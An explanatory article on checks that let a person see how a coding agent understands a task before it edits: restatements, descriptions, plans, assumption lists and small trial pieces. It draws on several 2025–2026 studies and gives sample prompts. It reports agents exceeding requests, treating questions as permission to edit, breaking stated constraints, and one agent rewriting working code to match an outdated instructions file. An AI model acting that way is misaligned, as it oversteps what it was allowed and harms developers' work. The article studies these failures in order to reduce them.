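# Asking an AI model to show how it understands a task before it makes changes

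## What these checks are and what they can reveal

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands over many steps. The person who gives it a task often sees only the finished change, and has to work out from that whether the agent understood the task as intended. They can check earlier by asking the agent, before it changes anything, to restate the request, describe the code it is about to work on, write a plan, list its assumptions, or do a small piece of the work for inspection. Each of these lets the person see how the model interprets the task and correct misunderstandings while doing so still takes little work. The same checks work for interface and visual design.

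*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a made-up case in which a company's agent has to produce a quarterly report. The agent spends thirty actions building a table on calendar quarters before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, which at many companies begin in a different month. The paper proposes a clarifying question at step two. A one-sentence restatement would also have worked, and it is easier for the agent, which has to notice that "quarter" has two meanings before it can ask which one the user meant. For a restatement, it only has to say what it is about to do, such as "I will total the figures for January to March, April to June and so on", and the user notices the problem. The restatement does have to be specific, because "I will produce the quarterly report" would not have shown the user which quarters the agent had in mind.

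The agent's mistake was in its task representation, its understanding of the task, including the goal, the material it works on, the constraints and the intended result. A model has a task representation even if it has not put it into words, and the words it does produce may not match what drives its behaviour. A checkpoint is a pause in which the model shows its understanding so that a person can correct it before the model makes changes. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding-agent sessions, includes one where the agent pauses to confirm which workflow the user prefers and offers a set of options. A checkpoint could have helped in another session, where the user asked for an update to a README file, the agent started running installation commands, and the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

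### Why requests leave gaps

An underspecified request leaves out something needed to get the intended result. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds that the omission must allow several valid but inconsistent behaviours, which is probably true of most hurried requests. People often know what they have left out. In *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation* (Eibl, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay, 2025), 16 students and developers thought aloud while giving coding tasks to AI assistants. In 20 of 48 tasks, the written prompt omitted at least one requirement that the participant had already said aloud. The assistants in that study are now old (one ran on GPT-3.5), but this finding is about how people write prompts.

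Some gaps are ambiguities, where the request can be read in several ways, each with a complete answer, as with the quarters. Others are missing facts, as when an agent is told to "use the latest dataset" but doesn't know where the datasets are. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction and also tests how agents cope when details are removed from well-specified tasks. In a comparison using Gemini 3 Flash, replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could do more harm than deleting it. The vague phrase often led the agent to make a confident wrong assumption, while deleting the detail gave it a chance to notice that something was missing.

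An assumption here is a choice the model makes to fill a gap in the request. Many assumptions are right. Yang and colleagues drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers, describing products) and left some of them out of the prompts. In 41.1% of cases, the models met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well guess better, but the gap suggests that people should check the model's assumptions about special cases most carefully.

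An implicit requirement is a condition that the result must meet but the request does not state. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 163 real changes to Python and Java projects, includes an example from OpenRefine, a program for cleaning data. The reported bug is that importing tab-separated (TSV) files strips spaces from the ends of values even when the user has switched trimming off. A correct fix must leave the import of comma-separated (CSV) files exactly as it is, but the bug report does not mention this. Zhou and colleagues found an average of 4.5 implicit requirements per task, and failures to recover requirements accounted for between 24.5% and 46.0% of all runs, depending on the agent and model.

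### Three mismatches that look alike

A user looking at a bad result can't easily tell whether the model misunderstood the goal, misunderstood the code, files or system it was changing, or understood both and executed badly. A check before the work starts can expose either misunderstanding, but it cannot expose a bug that the model has not written yet.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back, and kept 16,118 episodes. In 26.95% of them, the agent had misread the developer's intent, for instance by building an infinite scroll for someone who wanted numbered pages. In 11.56%, it had misdiagnosed the project, such as by blaming the cache for a build failure that came from a particular file. In 17.82%, it attempted the right task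 but wrote faulty code. An episode can have several labels, so these shares overlap. They cover only problems that developers visibly objected to. A developer who quietly fixes a small bug leaves no trace in the log, so the figure for faulty code is probably too low.

The largest class in that study, at 38.33% of episodes, doesn't fit neatly into any of the three mismatches. In these episodes the agent broke a constraint that the developer had stated, and Tang and colleagues attribute about three quarters of them to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. One developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column and got a full migration workflow. An agent like that might have restated the constraint correctly and then broken it anyway, so even a careful restatement leaves many of the problems that annoy developers unsolved.

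Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, also separate failures of understanding from failures of skill. They examined 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks and looked for the error that determined each failure. In 57.9% of runs, the agent had ignored, forgotten or misinterpreted information already available to it. In 32.8%, it lacked the knowledge or ability to do the job, and the remainder failed mostly because of obstacles in the environment. The runs used models from 2025 on benchmark tasks with no user present, but the results give reason to think that many failures start with a wrong belief that somebody could in principle have pointed out.

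*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for training coding agents, has a workable rule for sorting complaints after the fact. If the direction was wrong ("That's not what I meant"), the agent misunderstood. If the direction was right but the code has a bug, as when the user pastes in an error log, the agent executed badly. The rule does not distinguish between an agent that misread the goal and one that misread the material it was working with. One way to tell these apart is to ask who or what could contradict the agent. Only the user can settle what the user wanted, but anyone who can read the code can check a claim about it.

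An agent that misreads its material can damage working code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with projects whose AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for agents, no longer matched the code. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, rewrote working code to match the outdated file, removing a median of 198 lines. When the researchers restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Anthropic's Claude Code never rewrote existing code. After the researchers added one sentence of instruction, Codex CLI stopped rewriting working code, and both agents reported the conflicts they found.

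### Five things to ask for

A restatement is the model's account, in its own words, of what it has been asked to do. It takes the least effort of these checks and exposes misread goals, as in the examples of the calendar quarters, the infinite scroll, and the README that the agent took as a cue to install something. It reveals little about whether the model understands the material, since a model can restate a request perfectly and still misunderstand the program.

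The person can ask the agent to describe the existing structure: which files matter, how they depend on each other, and what conventions they follow. A description that compared AGENTS.md with the actual code would have shown the developer the conflict before any lines were deleted. Asking for a description also makes the agent look at the project before it answers, which matters because Tang and colleagues trace 41% of wrong project diagnoses to agents that acted before gathering enough of the project's state.

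A plan is a written account of the changes the model intends to make, where and in what order, and how it will check them. It connects the goal to the material, so it can expose errors that don't appear in a good restatement or a good description. With the OpenRefine bug, for example, an agent could accurately restate the complaint and describe the import code, yet still intend to change how spaces are handled for every format that uses separators. A reader could catch this in the plan, but only if they knew that CSV import has to stay as it is. Plans also show scope. In 10.20% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected, the agent went beyond the request, sometimes by adding infrastructure nobody had asked for and sometimes by treating a question as permission to edit.

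The person can also ask for a list of assumptions or open questions, which exposes gaps in the request that the model has filled or is about to fill. For the OpenRefine bug, a useful question would be whether the fix should apply to all separator-based imports. However, a model can only list assumptions that it recognises as assumptions. Acting on an unverified assumption was the most common trigger of decisive errors in the runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, at 30.7%. In their example, an agent tried to create a directory with `sudo`, the command that grants administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". This meant that `sudo` was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and created the directory somewhere else. A list written before the first command could not have included that assumption, because it came from the command's output, and by then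 the agent was treating it as a fact.

The last option is a small piece of the work, such as one test, one example of the output or a draft of one screen. It can expose a misreading that a restatement would miss. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader expects 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number. Another expects 1, 3, 4, dropping the 2 entirely because it occurred twice. Both would approve the restatement "I will remove the duplicates", but one test with an expected answer would show which reading is meant. A small piece of work also runs in the real environment, so it might have revealed the missing `sudo` early, and it gives a first look at how well the model executes, which a description or plan cannot.

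### Planning for the model and planning for the person

People ask models to plan for two easily confused reasons. One is to improve the model's reasoning. For example, chain-of-thought prompting has a model write out intermediate steps before it answers, which can help even if nobody reads them. The other is to give a person something to correct, which is the purpose of all five checks above.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the same separation in *NeuroSync*. They built a system for people who need code in their work but have little programming experience. It draws a graph of the subtasks that a language model has inferred from the user's prompt, and generates code only after the user has edited the graph. They chose a graph because a prompt reduces a goal with many parts to a line of text, and these users cannot easily read the code that comes back.

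If planning raises a benchmark score with no human involved, that is evidence about the model's reasoning, but not about whether a person reading the plan would have caught anything. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own benchmark, which grades how well agents plan but lets them run from start to finish without feedback. Guiding the model and informing a human reader may even conflict, since a plan long enough to guide a model through every file could be too long for anyone to read carefully.

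### Where the practice comes from

Checking an instruction by repeating it is much older than AI. Pilots read an air traffic controller's clearance back so that the controller can catch a mishearing, and nurses do the same with a doctor's telephone order. In software engineering, customers and developers review a written specification together before anyone builds from it. Zhou and colleagues interviewed ten experienced engineers at large companies about what they clarify before they start, and the engineers listed business rules, interfaces, naming conventions and the exact meaning of data fields as well as a feature's purpose. People prompting AI models have mostly skipped such checks. Yang and colleagues describe them writing a short prompt, seeing what goes wrong and adding another instruction.

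In coding tools, the idea dates back to the first models that wrote code. Lahiri traces it to TiCoder, a research system that followed OpenAI's 2021 Codex model. TiCoder finds out what users meant by asking them to accept or reject proposed tests. Coding assistants of that period completed a line or a short block at a time, and developers looked at each suggestion before accepting it, so there was less need for a separate check. Agents that edit many files on their own do so without the developer reviewing each change first.

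Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, split its product into a Plan phase, in which the agent explores and asks questions, and an Act phase, in which it works without interruption. It did so because, according to its post *Why Human Intent Matters More as AI Capabilities Grow*, a model with tools for writing files tends to start writing before it has understood the requirements. This is a vendor's account of its own design, and some of the support is thin. For example, the post advises against correcting an agent midway, but the study it cites measured how the position of information in a long text affects models' use of it, and did not test interruptions. A setting like Cline's Plan phase is commonly called plan mode. The agent may read and ask questions, but it is instructed not to change anything, or technically blocked from doing so, until the user approves a plan.

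## When a check is worth its cost, and how early it must come

A check takes some of the person's time on every task, but it saves work only when the model has misread something and the person notices. On average, then, it pays when

(chance of a misreading) × (chance the reviewer catches it) × (rework saved) > (time to write and read the answer)

Two made-up cases show how much the value of a check can vary. Suppose that on a change across many files, the model has a 30% chance of misreading the task, the reviewer catches half of all misreadings, and each catch saves an hour. The check saves an average of 0.3 × 0.5 × 60 = 9 minutes, so a plan that takes three minutes to produce and read is well worth the time. On a small fix, where the chance of a misreading is 5% and each catch saves ten minutes, the check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 minutes. Those 15 seconds are enough to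 glance at a one-line restatement of the task, but not to read a plan.

These inputs are guesses, and good ones are hard to make. The share of misread requests that Tang and colleagues found is a poor guide to ordinary tasks, because they counted only episodes in which the developer objected. A rough guess is often enough, because the formula also gives the chance of a misreading above which a check saves more time than it takes. With the same 50% catch rate, a three-minute plan that protects an hour of work saves time once that chance passes 10%. If the plan protects only ten minutes of work, the chance has to pass 60%, and if misreadings are that likely, rewriting the request is probably better.

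*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) uses a simpler formula, in which the value of clarification is the expected loss without it minus its cost. Leaving out the catch rate is reasonable for a direct question, because the user's answer usually settles the matter, but a plan helps only if the reader spots what is wrong with it. In the large-change example, omitting the catch rate would double the check's value to 18 minutes.

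Anthropic's guide to Claude Code suggests skipping the plan if you could describe the diff (the set of changed lines) in one sentence. It recommends planning when the user is unsure of the approach, when the change touches several files, or when the user doesn't know the code. The one-sentence rule is a decent substitute for the arithmetic, since a change that short usually leaves little to misread or redo. It fails when a short change has serious consequences, such as deleting the old customer table. The advice about unfamiliar code is less clear-cut, because people who don't know the code probably leave more out of their requests but are also less likely to notice a mistake in the plan.

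Many developers already check an agent's plan before it starts work. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reviews the plan for a vague request before the agent "does a ton of work", and mentions both the time and the cost of tokens (the units of text that models process and vendors charge for). *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who focus their supervision on planning so that they have less to supervise later. These accounts are evidence of what developers expect to save, but neither measures the saving.

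### What a check costs in practice

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) had 24 people do one spreadsheet task with a plan mode and a similar one without it. With the plan mode, people spent fewer turns refining the spreadsheet after the agent had started editing (1.4 on average, against 2.2), and the model generated about 11,000 tokens instead of 17,000. But they took longer overall, at 10.4 minutes against 8.8, and ended up with similar spreadsheets. Planning took about a minute and a half more than it saved, roughly as expected from the arithmetic for tasks with so little to redo. Participants still preferred the plan mode on most measures, so they evidently cared about more than time. The researchers work at Microsoft, which has since released the feature in Excel.

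The agent's own planning also costs money, though perhaps less than expected. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports a test on 80 command-line tasks in which GPT-5.4 had to research, plan, implement and verify in that order, and no person read the plans. At the lowest reasoning setting, this requirement raised the cost by 56% and left accuracy unchanged. At the medium setting, it raised the cost by 6%, and the agent solved eight tasks it had failed without the requirement but failed four it had solved. At the high setting, it lowered the cost by 7%, and the agent gained five tasks and lost two. The differences in accuracy are small enough to be luck.

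The formula leaves out waiting time. If the agent stops for approval while the user is at lunch, the task stalls. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of several agents that share one busy person, with separate penalties for interrupting the person, for the time they spend answering, and for every period that a task stays unfinished. In this model, an agent with other work to do can gain by asking sooner, because the person may answer while the agent works on the parts that don't depend on the question. A restatement suits this well, since the agent can post it and keep reading files, without editing any, until the user replies.

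The agent can also search for the answer in old records or the project's tests. In the model, each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is there. If the records contain the answer with probability 50%, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of succeeding. After two failures, a third search has a 10% chance. At some point, asking becomes a better choice than searching again.

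Checking often may also make each check less useful. Anthropic's guide warns that when users are asked to permit each action, by the tenth approval they are just clicking through. If the same happens with plans, a user who demands one for every typo fix will read the important one less carefully, and the catch rate in the formula will fall.

### How quickly a correction loses its value

The rework term grows as the agent works, so a correction is usually worth less the later it arrives. Gulati and colleagues tried to measure how fast its value falls. They used 84 task variants from a collection by Pu and colleagues, who had removed details from well-specified requests. Gulati's team supplied the missing detail while the agent was working, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after the agent had taken 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the number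 of actions the same model had needed with the full request. In two other conditions, the agent either had the full request from the start or never got the missing detail. With three attempts per condition, the experiment came to over 6,000 runs.

The tasks came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (short tasks using software tools), TheAgentCompany (office work at a simulated company) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real code). The score is pass@3, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds, averaged over tasks and models. It can be much higher than the success rate of a single attempt. If every attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, pass@3 would be 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78.

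These are the most informative results. A unit is one task variant attempted by one model.

| Missing information | Benchmark | Units | Full request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | MCP-Atlas | 18 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input | MCP-Atlas | 28 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal | SWE-Bench Pro | 21 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
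| Input | SWE-Bench Pro | 24 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint | SWE-Bench Pro | 31 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, telling the agent its goal 10% of the way through a task was nearly as good as telling it at the start, but by 70% it made no difference. The trajectories were 6 to 20 actions long, so 10% means after the first action or two. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for spreadsheets, and the models chose JSON instead of CSV. A correction at 10% fixed this. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and at 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

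Missing inputs, such as which table holds the customer records, lower the agent's score less at first because it can often find them by searching. But when the input arrived 90% of the way through, the agent scored 0.25, below the 0.33 it scored when the input was never supplied.

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a bound on the value of information (VOI), here the improvement in the score that a clarification brings:

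VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the agent's commitment at time t, meaning the share of its actions that depend on the missing information. For goals on MCP-Atlas, VOI(0) is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. If three quarters of the work rests on the wrong goal by the time the correction arrives, the correction can add at most 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. That equals the gain at 30%, but the match is not evidence for the bound, because the paper bases the shape of C on how workflows usually run and does not measure it. The paper's definition is also slightly off, because it counts C as a share of the actions taken *so far*. If the first action relied on the wrong goal, C would be 1 and the correction would be worthless. A share of all the actions in the task would fit the argument better. The bound also assumes that nobody can undo a committed action, which is often false for code.

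According to the paper's abstract, any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking, but the paper's coding results contradict this. On SWE-Bench Pro, supplying a constraint 90% of the way through the task still gave a score of 0.68, against 0.56 for never supplying it. Supplying goals and inputs late also helped. The only clear case of harm in the table is the late input on MCP-Atlas, and with 28 units, a gap of 0.08 is about two units. The body of the paper does concede that late constraints did not push performance below the baseline.

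The coding rows are weak evidence about timing, though. With the full request, the model finished some of those tasks in a single action, so all five corrections arrived at the same moment, which flattens the curve. The goal row falls to 0.67 and rises back to 0.81, which is probably noise. On TheAgentCompany, agents mostly failed even with the full request, and the timing of goal information made no reliable difference. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers found a significant benefit only for goals and constraints whose absence causes failure, and only up to 30% of the trajectory.

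The measure of wasted work is steadier. It counts actions taken before the correction that did not appear in the runs with the full request. On TheAgentCompany, the share of such actions rose from 0% to 21.7% as the correction moved from 10% to 90% of the way through the run. On SWE-Bench Pro, their number rose from 0.7 to 10.4. Some of these actions were useful exploration, so the figures are upper limits on wasted work, but the trend matches the arithmetic.

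The models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on MCP-Atlas only, DeepSeek V3.2) are now several generations old, and the researchers all work at PwC, the accounting and consulting firm. It seems safe to conclude that a person should settle the goal before the agent starts building, but the exact percentages should not carry much weight.

### Leaving it to the model to ask

People would have less need to request a check if models reliably asked about missing information at the right moment. Gulati and colleagues also ran 100 office-work sessions with each of three models, this time letting the models ask a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. Gulati and colleagues call these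 sessions unscripted, but the prompt told the models that critical information might be missing and that they should ask for it. Without that instruction, the models would probably have asked less. GPT-5.2 asked questions in more sessions than Claude but completed only 3% of its sessions, compared with Claude's 11%.

Newer models do much better when they have to ask questions first. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks built from real software jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, with a language model playing the client. Without contact with the client, GPT-5.6 Luna passed all the tests on 6% of the tasks and GLM-5.3 Flash on 5%. When they had to finish their questions before writing code, the figures rose to 49% and 39%. The gain would probably be smaller in everyday work, because these tests depended on details, such as how to start the program, that the agent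 often had to get from the client.

Li and colleagues also let the same two models mix questions with coding. The pass rates fell to 26% and 13%, even though the agents could still ask everything at the start. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused outdated assumptions with current requirements as the answers came in. Another possibility is that agents start coding too soon when they can ask questions later. Either way, the result supports asking questions in a separate step before coding, at least for new software and for these two models, which were among the cheapest tested.

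An early check will still miss some requirements. In the original conversations between freelancers and clients, some requirements were missing from the first request but stated later. On average, 69.2% of these came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came up later, and the client may not have thought of some of them until then.

### The case against planning first

One objection is that the agent writes a plan before it has found the real difficulties in the code, so the user spends time approving steps that may not work. The missing `sudo` command in the study by Zhao and colleagues was one such difficulty.

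*PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has the best answer on timing, which is to plan just before the agent first edits the source code. In 500 runs in which the model Qwen3-coder repaired real bugs, that edit came at a median of 60% of the way through. Until then the agent had mostly been reading files, reproducing the bug and running tests. The paper's system blocks the first edit, has a second model write a repair plan from everything the agent has found so far, and then lets the agent continue. Plans written earlier had too little evidence behind them, and plans written later had to overturn changes the agent had already built on. The paper reports a 16.8% improvement in the rate of solved tasks in one setup, though some of that may come from the planner, GPT-5.6 Sol, being the stronger model. No person reviewed the plans, but this timing makes sense for human review too.

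The best moment is 10% in one study and 60% in the other because the user can settle the goal before the agent opens any files, while a repair plan depends on facts the agent has to find first. For a large change, it therefore makes sense for the agent to restate the goal at the start and present a plan just before the first edit. If the agent has misread the goal, waiting for the plan to find out would waste all the reading in between.

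The quality of a plan may also be a poor predictor of the result. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), the correlation between a plan's judged quality and success on the task was at most 0.181, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. This is a reason not to spend half an hour polishing a plan, but it is a weaker reason not to read one, because a reader checking whether the agent has understood them is looking for something more specific than general quality.

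Kellogg's March 2026 blog post *Plan Mode Is A Trap* argues that planning invites needless complexity. He asked 10 to 15 job candidates to build the same small web app with any AI tools they liked, and noticed that the more time they spent planning, the longer and more complex the implementation became. He calls the correlation almost perfect but says he doesn't know why it exists. He suspects that the person and the model push each other towards grander designs, and that a model given little information about the setting plans for every worst case. He recommends telling the agent who will use the app, how solid it has to be and what tends to break.

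That advice is good whether or not he is right about planning. His evidence is thin, since he publishes no data, and candidates who want to impress an interviewer might both plan longer and build more. Agents also write bloated code without a planning phase. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents little more than an instruction to solve the problem, and their code was 2.3 times as verbose as that of 473 open-source projects. In the spreadsheet study by Kumar and colleagues, people who made a household budget with the plan mode had fewer tables (a median of 4.5, against 10.5 without it) and fewer sheets.

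However, that plan mode limited plans to seven one-sentence steps and kept out technical details, whereas Kellogg says his candidates got stuck discussing technologies. The length and content of the plan may matter more than whether there is one. A short plan makes an unwanted database easy to see and remove, but only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan they were shown.

### Trying and rewinding

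Instead of checking the agent's understanding first, the user can let it attempt the task and discard the result if it is wrong. Anthropic suggests this for risky ideas, in place of careful planning. Claude Code saves a snapshot of the files before each edit, and the user can restore the files, the conversation or both.

The rework term is smaller when changes are quick to undo. In the example of the large change, a misreading wasted an hour. Suppose instead that the agent works alone for ten minutes, the user sees within three minutes that the result is wrong, and rewinding is instant. The loss is then 13 minutes, and a check beforehand saves an expected 0.3 × 0.5 × 13, or about two minutes, so a three-minute plan would take longer than the time it saves. If the user does something else during those ten minutes, the check is worth even less. An attempt may also show the user more than a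 plan would, because many people can judge a working screen but not a description of the code behind it.

This works only if the user can see the misreading in the result. Someone who tries the OpenRefine fix on a TSV file will see that the spaces are back but may never notice that CSV import has also changed. If they don't notice, they will keep the attempt, and being able to rewind it won't help. A plan that mentions "all separator-based formats" would at least give them a hint.

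The agent's actions also have to be reversible. Anthropic warns that the snapshots cover only changes made with Claude Code's file-editing tools, not those made by shell commands or outside programs. Rewinding will not restore a deleted database table or recall an email. Version control such as git covers more of the files, but it can't undo effects outside them. The person needs to see the plan before any action that can't be undone, even if the diff is short.

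A failed attempt can show the user what their request left out, and adding that to a new request is better than making a string of corrections. Anthropic advises clearing the conversation after two failed corrections on the same issue, because the failed approaches hinder the model. For a change that repeats across thousands of files, its guide suggests running the agent on two or three of them and refining the prompt based on what goes wrong before running the rest.

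## Asking for a description and a plan before code is changed

Suppose a developer wants an agent to fix the OpenRefine bug, in which TSV import strips spaces even when the `trimStrings` option is off. The developer could give the agent the bug report and let it start. Or they could first ask it to read the code without editing, restate the task, describe how the relevant code is structured, predict what would break if a named part changed, and then write a plan.

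The order matters because each answer depends on the ones before it. An agent that has misread the goal may describe the wrong part of the program, and its plan can then look sensible while solving a different problem. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code recommends a similar sequence (explore, plan, implement, commit). The first four requests here divide the exploring phase into pieces small enough to check, a choice based on reasoning rather than on an experiment.

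### The five requests

The first request gets the agent to look before it answers.

> Read this issue, anything it links to, and the code that imports TSV files. Don't change anything yet. Tell me which files you opened.

GitHub's *Implement a feature*, a guide to its command-line agent Copilot CLI, starts in much the same way. The sample prompt has the agent read an issue and its linked items, then "Summarize what needs to be implemented before we plan the work."

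The list of files is the part to check, because an agent that says only that it "reviewed the codebase", or names only folders, may be working from file names and a general idea of how import code looks. This first reading should be short, because it is wasted if the agent has misunderstood the goal. Anthropic also warns that Claude's performance degrades as its context window (the text it can hold at one time) fills up. For large investigations, Anthropic suggests using subagents, separate instances that read in their own context windows and send back summaries. The main agent receives only the summaries, so they need to include file names too.

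Next comes the restatement.

> In a few sentences, tell me what will behave differently when you've finished, what will behave exactly as before, and what you're leaving out of this change.

Most of the value is in the second and third parts. An answer like "I'll fix the whitespace problem in TSV import" only restates the request, which gives the developer nothing to disagree with and suggests that the agent hasn't worked out the limits of the change. The developer could ask whether CSV is affected, but only if they think of it. Asking what stays the same gives the agent a chance to mention CSV first.

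Once the goal is settled, the agent can read more widely and describe the code.

> Where does the program decide whether to trim whitespace in a TSV file? What calls that code, and which other formats use it? What conventions does the code around it follow? Give a file and function for each answer.

For OpenRefine, a good answer would name `SeparatorBasedImporter.parseOneFile`, the function that contains the branch for TSV files. A developer who has never opened that file can tell from the name that the function probably handles more than TSV.

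The developer can check the references by opening two or three of them, preferably the ones the change depends on. A slightly wrong line number does no harm, but if a function doesn't exist or does something else, the agent has described how such programs usually work instead of how this one does. "The import module uses configurable parsers for each format" has the same weakness, since it would be true of many programs. Anthropic advises asking the questions one would ask a senior engineer, and its examples are narrow. One is why some code calls `foo()` instead of `bar()` on line 333, which is hard to answer without reading that line.

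The fourth request has the agent use its description to make a prediction.

> If you changed how `parseOneFile` handles whitespace, what other behaviours would change? Which existing tests would fail, and which of those behaviours have no test?

In OpenRefine, the right answer depends on where in the function the change goes. An edit inside the TSV branch affects only TSV, while an edit outside it could also affect CSV. An answer like "Other imports might be affected" suggests that the agent hasn't traced which imports use the function. "Nothing else" could be correct, but the agent should include the search that led to it. The developer can check the agent's prediction about tests later. If the agent predicted that no CSV test would fail and one does, its description was wrong somewhere, and it's worth finding out where before going on.

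Only then does the developer ask for the plan.

> Write a plan. Name each file and function you'll edit and explain how the edit produces the new behaviour. List what must stay the same and the test that will show it. Then stop and wait for my answer.

Phrases such as "update the importer", "handle edge cases" and "add tests" are warning signs in a plan. They usually mean that the agent has put off decisions until it is writing code, when the developer can no longer correct them easily.

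The developer can put all five requests in one message, and for a medium-sized change that is often good enough. But the developer then can't correct the agent's restatement before the agent bases its other answers on it. For a trivial change, most of these requests are unnecessary.

### What agents tend to leave out

The SWE-RPG benchmark gives some idea of which parts of a plan need the most attention. Its requests come from 31 projects and are about 300 words long, but they still leave four or five requirements implicit on average. Zhou and colleagues ran three agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) with six models each, twice on each of the 163 tasks, for almost 5,900 runs.

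The agents solved the task in 31.5% of runs. In another 46.7%, about two thirds of the failures, their first mistake was in understanding the requirements or in planning. A judge model (GPT-5.6 Sol) read a shortened record of each failed run and picked the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong. On a sample of 50 failures, it agreed with human reviewers on 46. A run that missed a requirement and also had a bug therefore counts only as a requirements failure, so bad code was probably more common than the totals suggest.

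The balance between requirements failures and coding failures also depends on the tool around the model. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex and Claude Code solved nearly the same share of tasks (40.5% and 39.3%). But requirements failures made up 26.4% of runs in Codex and 40.5% in Claude Code, while coding failures made up 23.9% and 7.4%. A developer checking the agent's understanding would have had more errors to catch in Claude Code.

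Zhou and colleagues also wrote a reference plan for each task, and the judge looked for signs in each run that the agent had covered the plan's points. These are the average results across the six models, with the share of tasks solved.

| Agent | Where to make the change | How to make it | Constraints and validation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79.7% | 64.5% | 41.6% | 32.8% |
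| Codex | 65.6% | 49.0% | 37.1% | 28.5% |
| OpenCode | 43.8% | 31.1% | 24.8% | 33.0% |

All three agents were better at finding where to make a change than at working out what to change, and they were worst at identifying the conditions the change must respect and how to verify it. A developer who checks only that a plan names the right files has therefore checked the part that agents most often get right. Among the requirements, the agents did best on the purpose and scope of a change. Claude Code did worst on code structure and naming conventions, where it covered 54.2% of the reference points. Codex covered 42.0% of those points and 41.9% of the points about the exact meaning of data. This is why the third request includes a separate question about conventions.

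In the table, OpenCode covered the fewest points but solved slightly more tasks than the other agents. Perhaps it writes less about what it is doing, which would leave the judge less to find. If so, the percentages partly measure how much each agent writes down, and we can't conclude from them that a fuller plan leads to better code. They still matter to someone reviewing a plan, who can only correct what the agent has written.

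No person took part in the study, so it can't show whether a reader would have noticed the gaps. The judge searched the whole run, so a constraint the agent found halfway through the coding counted as covered. A plan written before the first edit might therefore cover fewer constraints than the table suggests, although an agent that has to list its constraints might also come up with more.

The references are imperfect too. Another model, GPT-5.4, drafted them from the issue, the code and the developers' finished change, and two of the researchers reviewed each one. Seeing the finished change makes it easy to mistake a choice the developers made for a requirement of the task. The order of the columns is the same for all three agents and is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

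### What to demand of a plan

The reference plans are themselves useful examples. On average they have 2.06 steps and 11.80 constraints, for a change of about 57 lines. Zhou and colleagues tested each step by having a coding agent follow it, and revised the step if the resulting code wasn't equivalent to what the developers had written. A plan for an ordinary change can apparently be sufficient with very few steps, as long as it states the constraints explicitly.

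Coding tools don't necessarily call for that. *Agent mode and Plan mode*, the documentation for the data company Snowflake's coding agent CoCo Desktop, describes plans with background findings, typically three to eight steps, a way to verify the work and a list of the most important files, but no separate heading for constraints. Anthropic's advice on written specifications for larger features comes closer, recommending that each one list the relevant files and interfaces, say what the feature won't cover, and finish with a test of the whole feature.

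A plan worth approving should contain:

- the goal, as a change in behaviour that somebody could observe;
- the files and functions that the agent will edit, and what else uses them;
- how each edit produces the new behaviour;
- the constraints, including behaviour that must not change, interfaces that other code relies on and conventions that the new code will follow;
- tests or commands with their expected results, at least one of which covers something that should stay the same;
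- any point on which the request is silent, with the agent's proposed answer.

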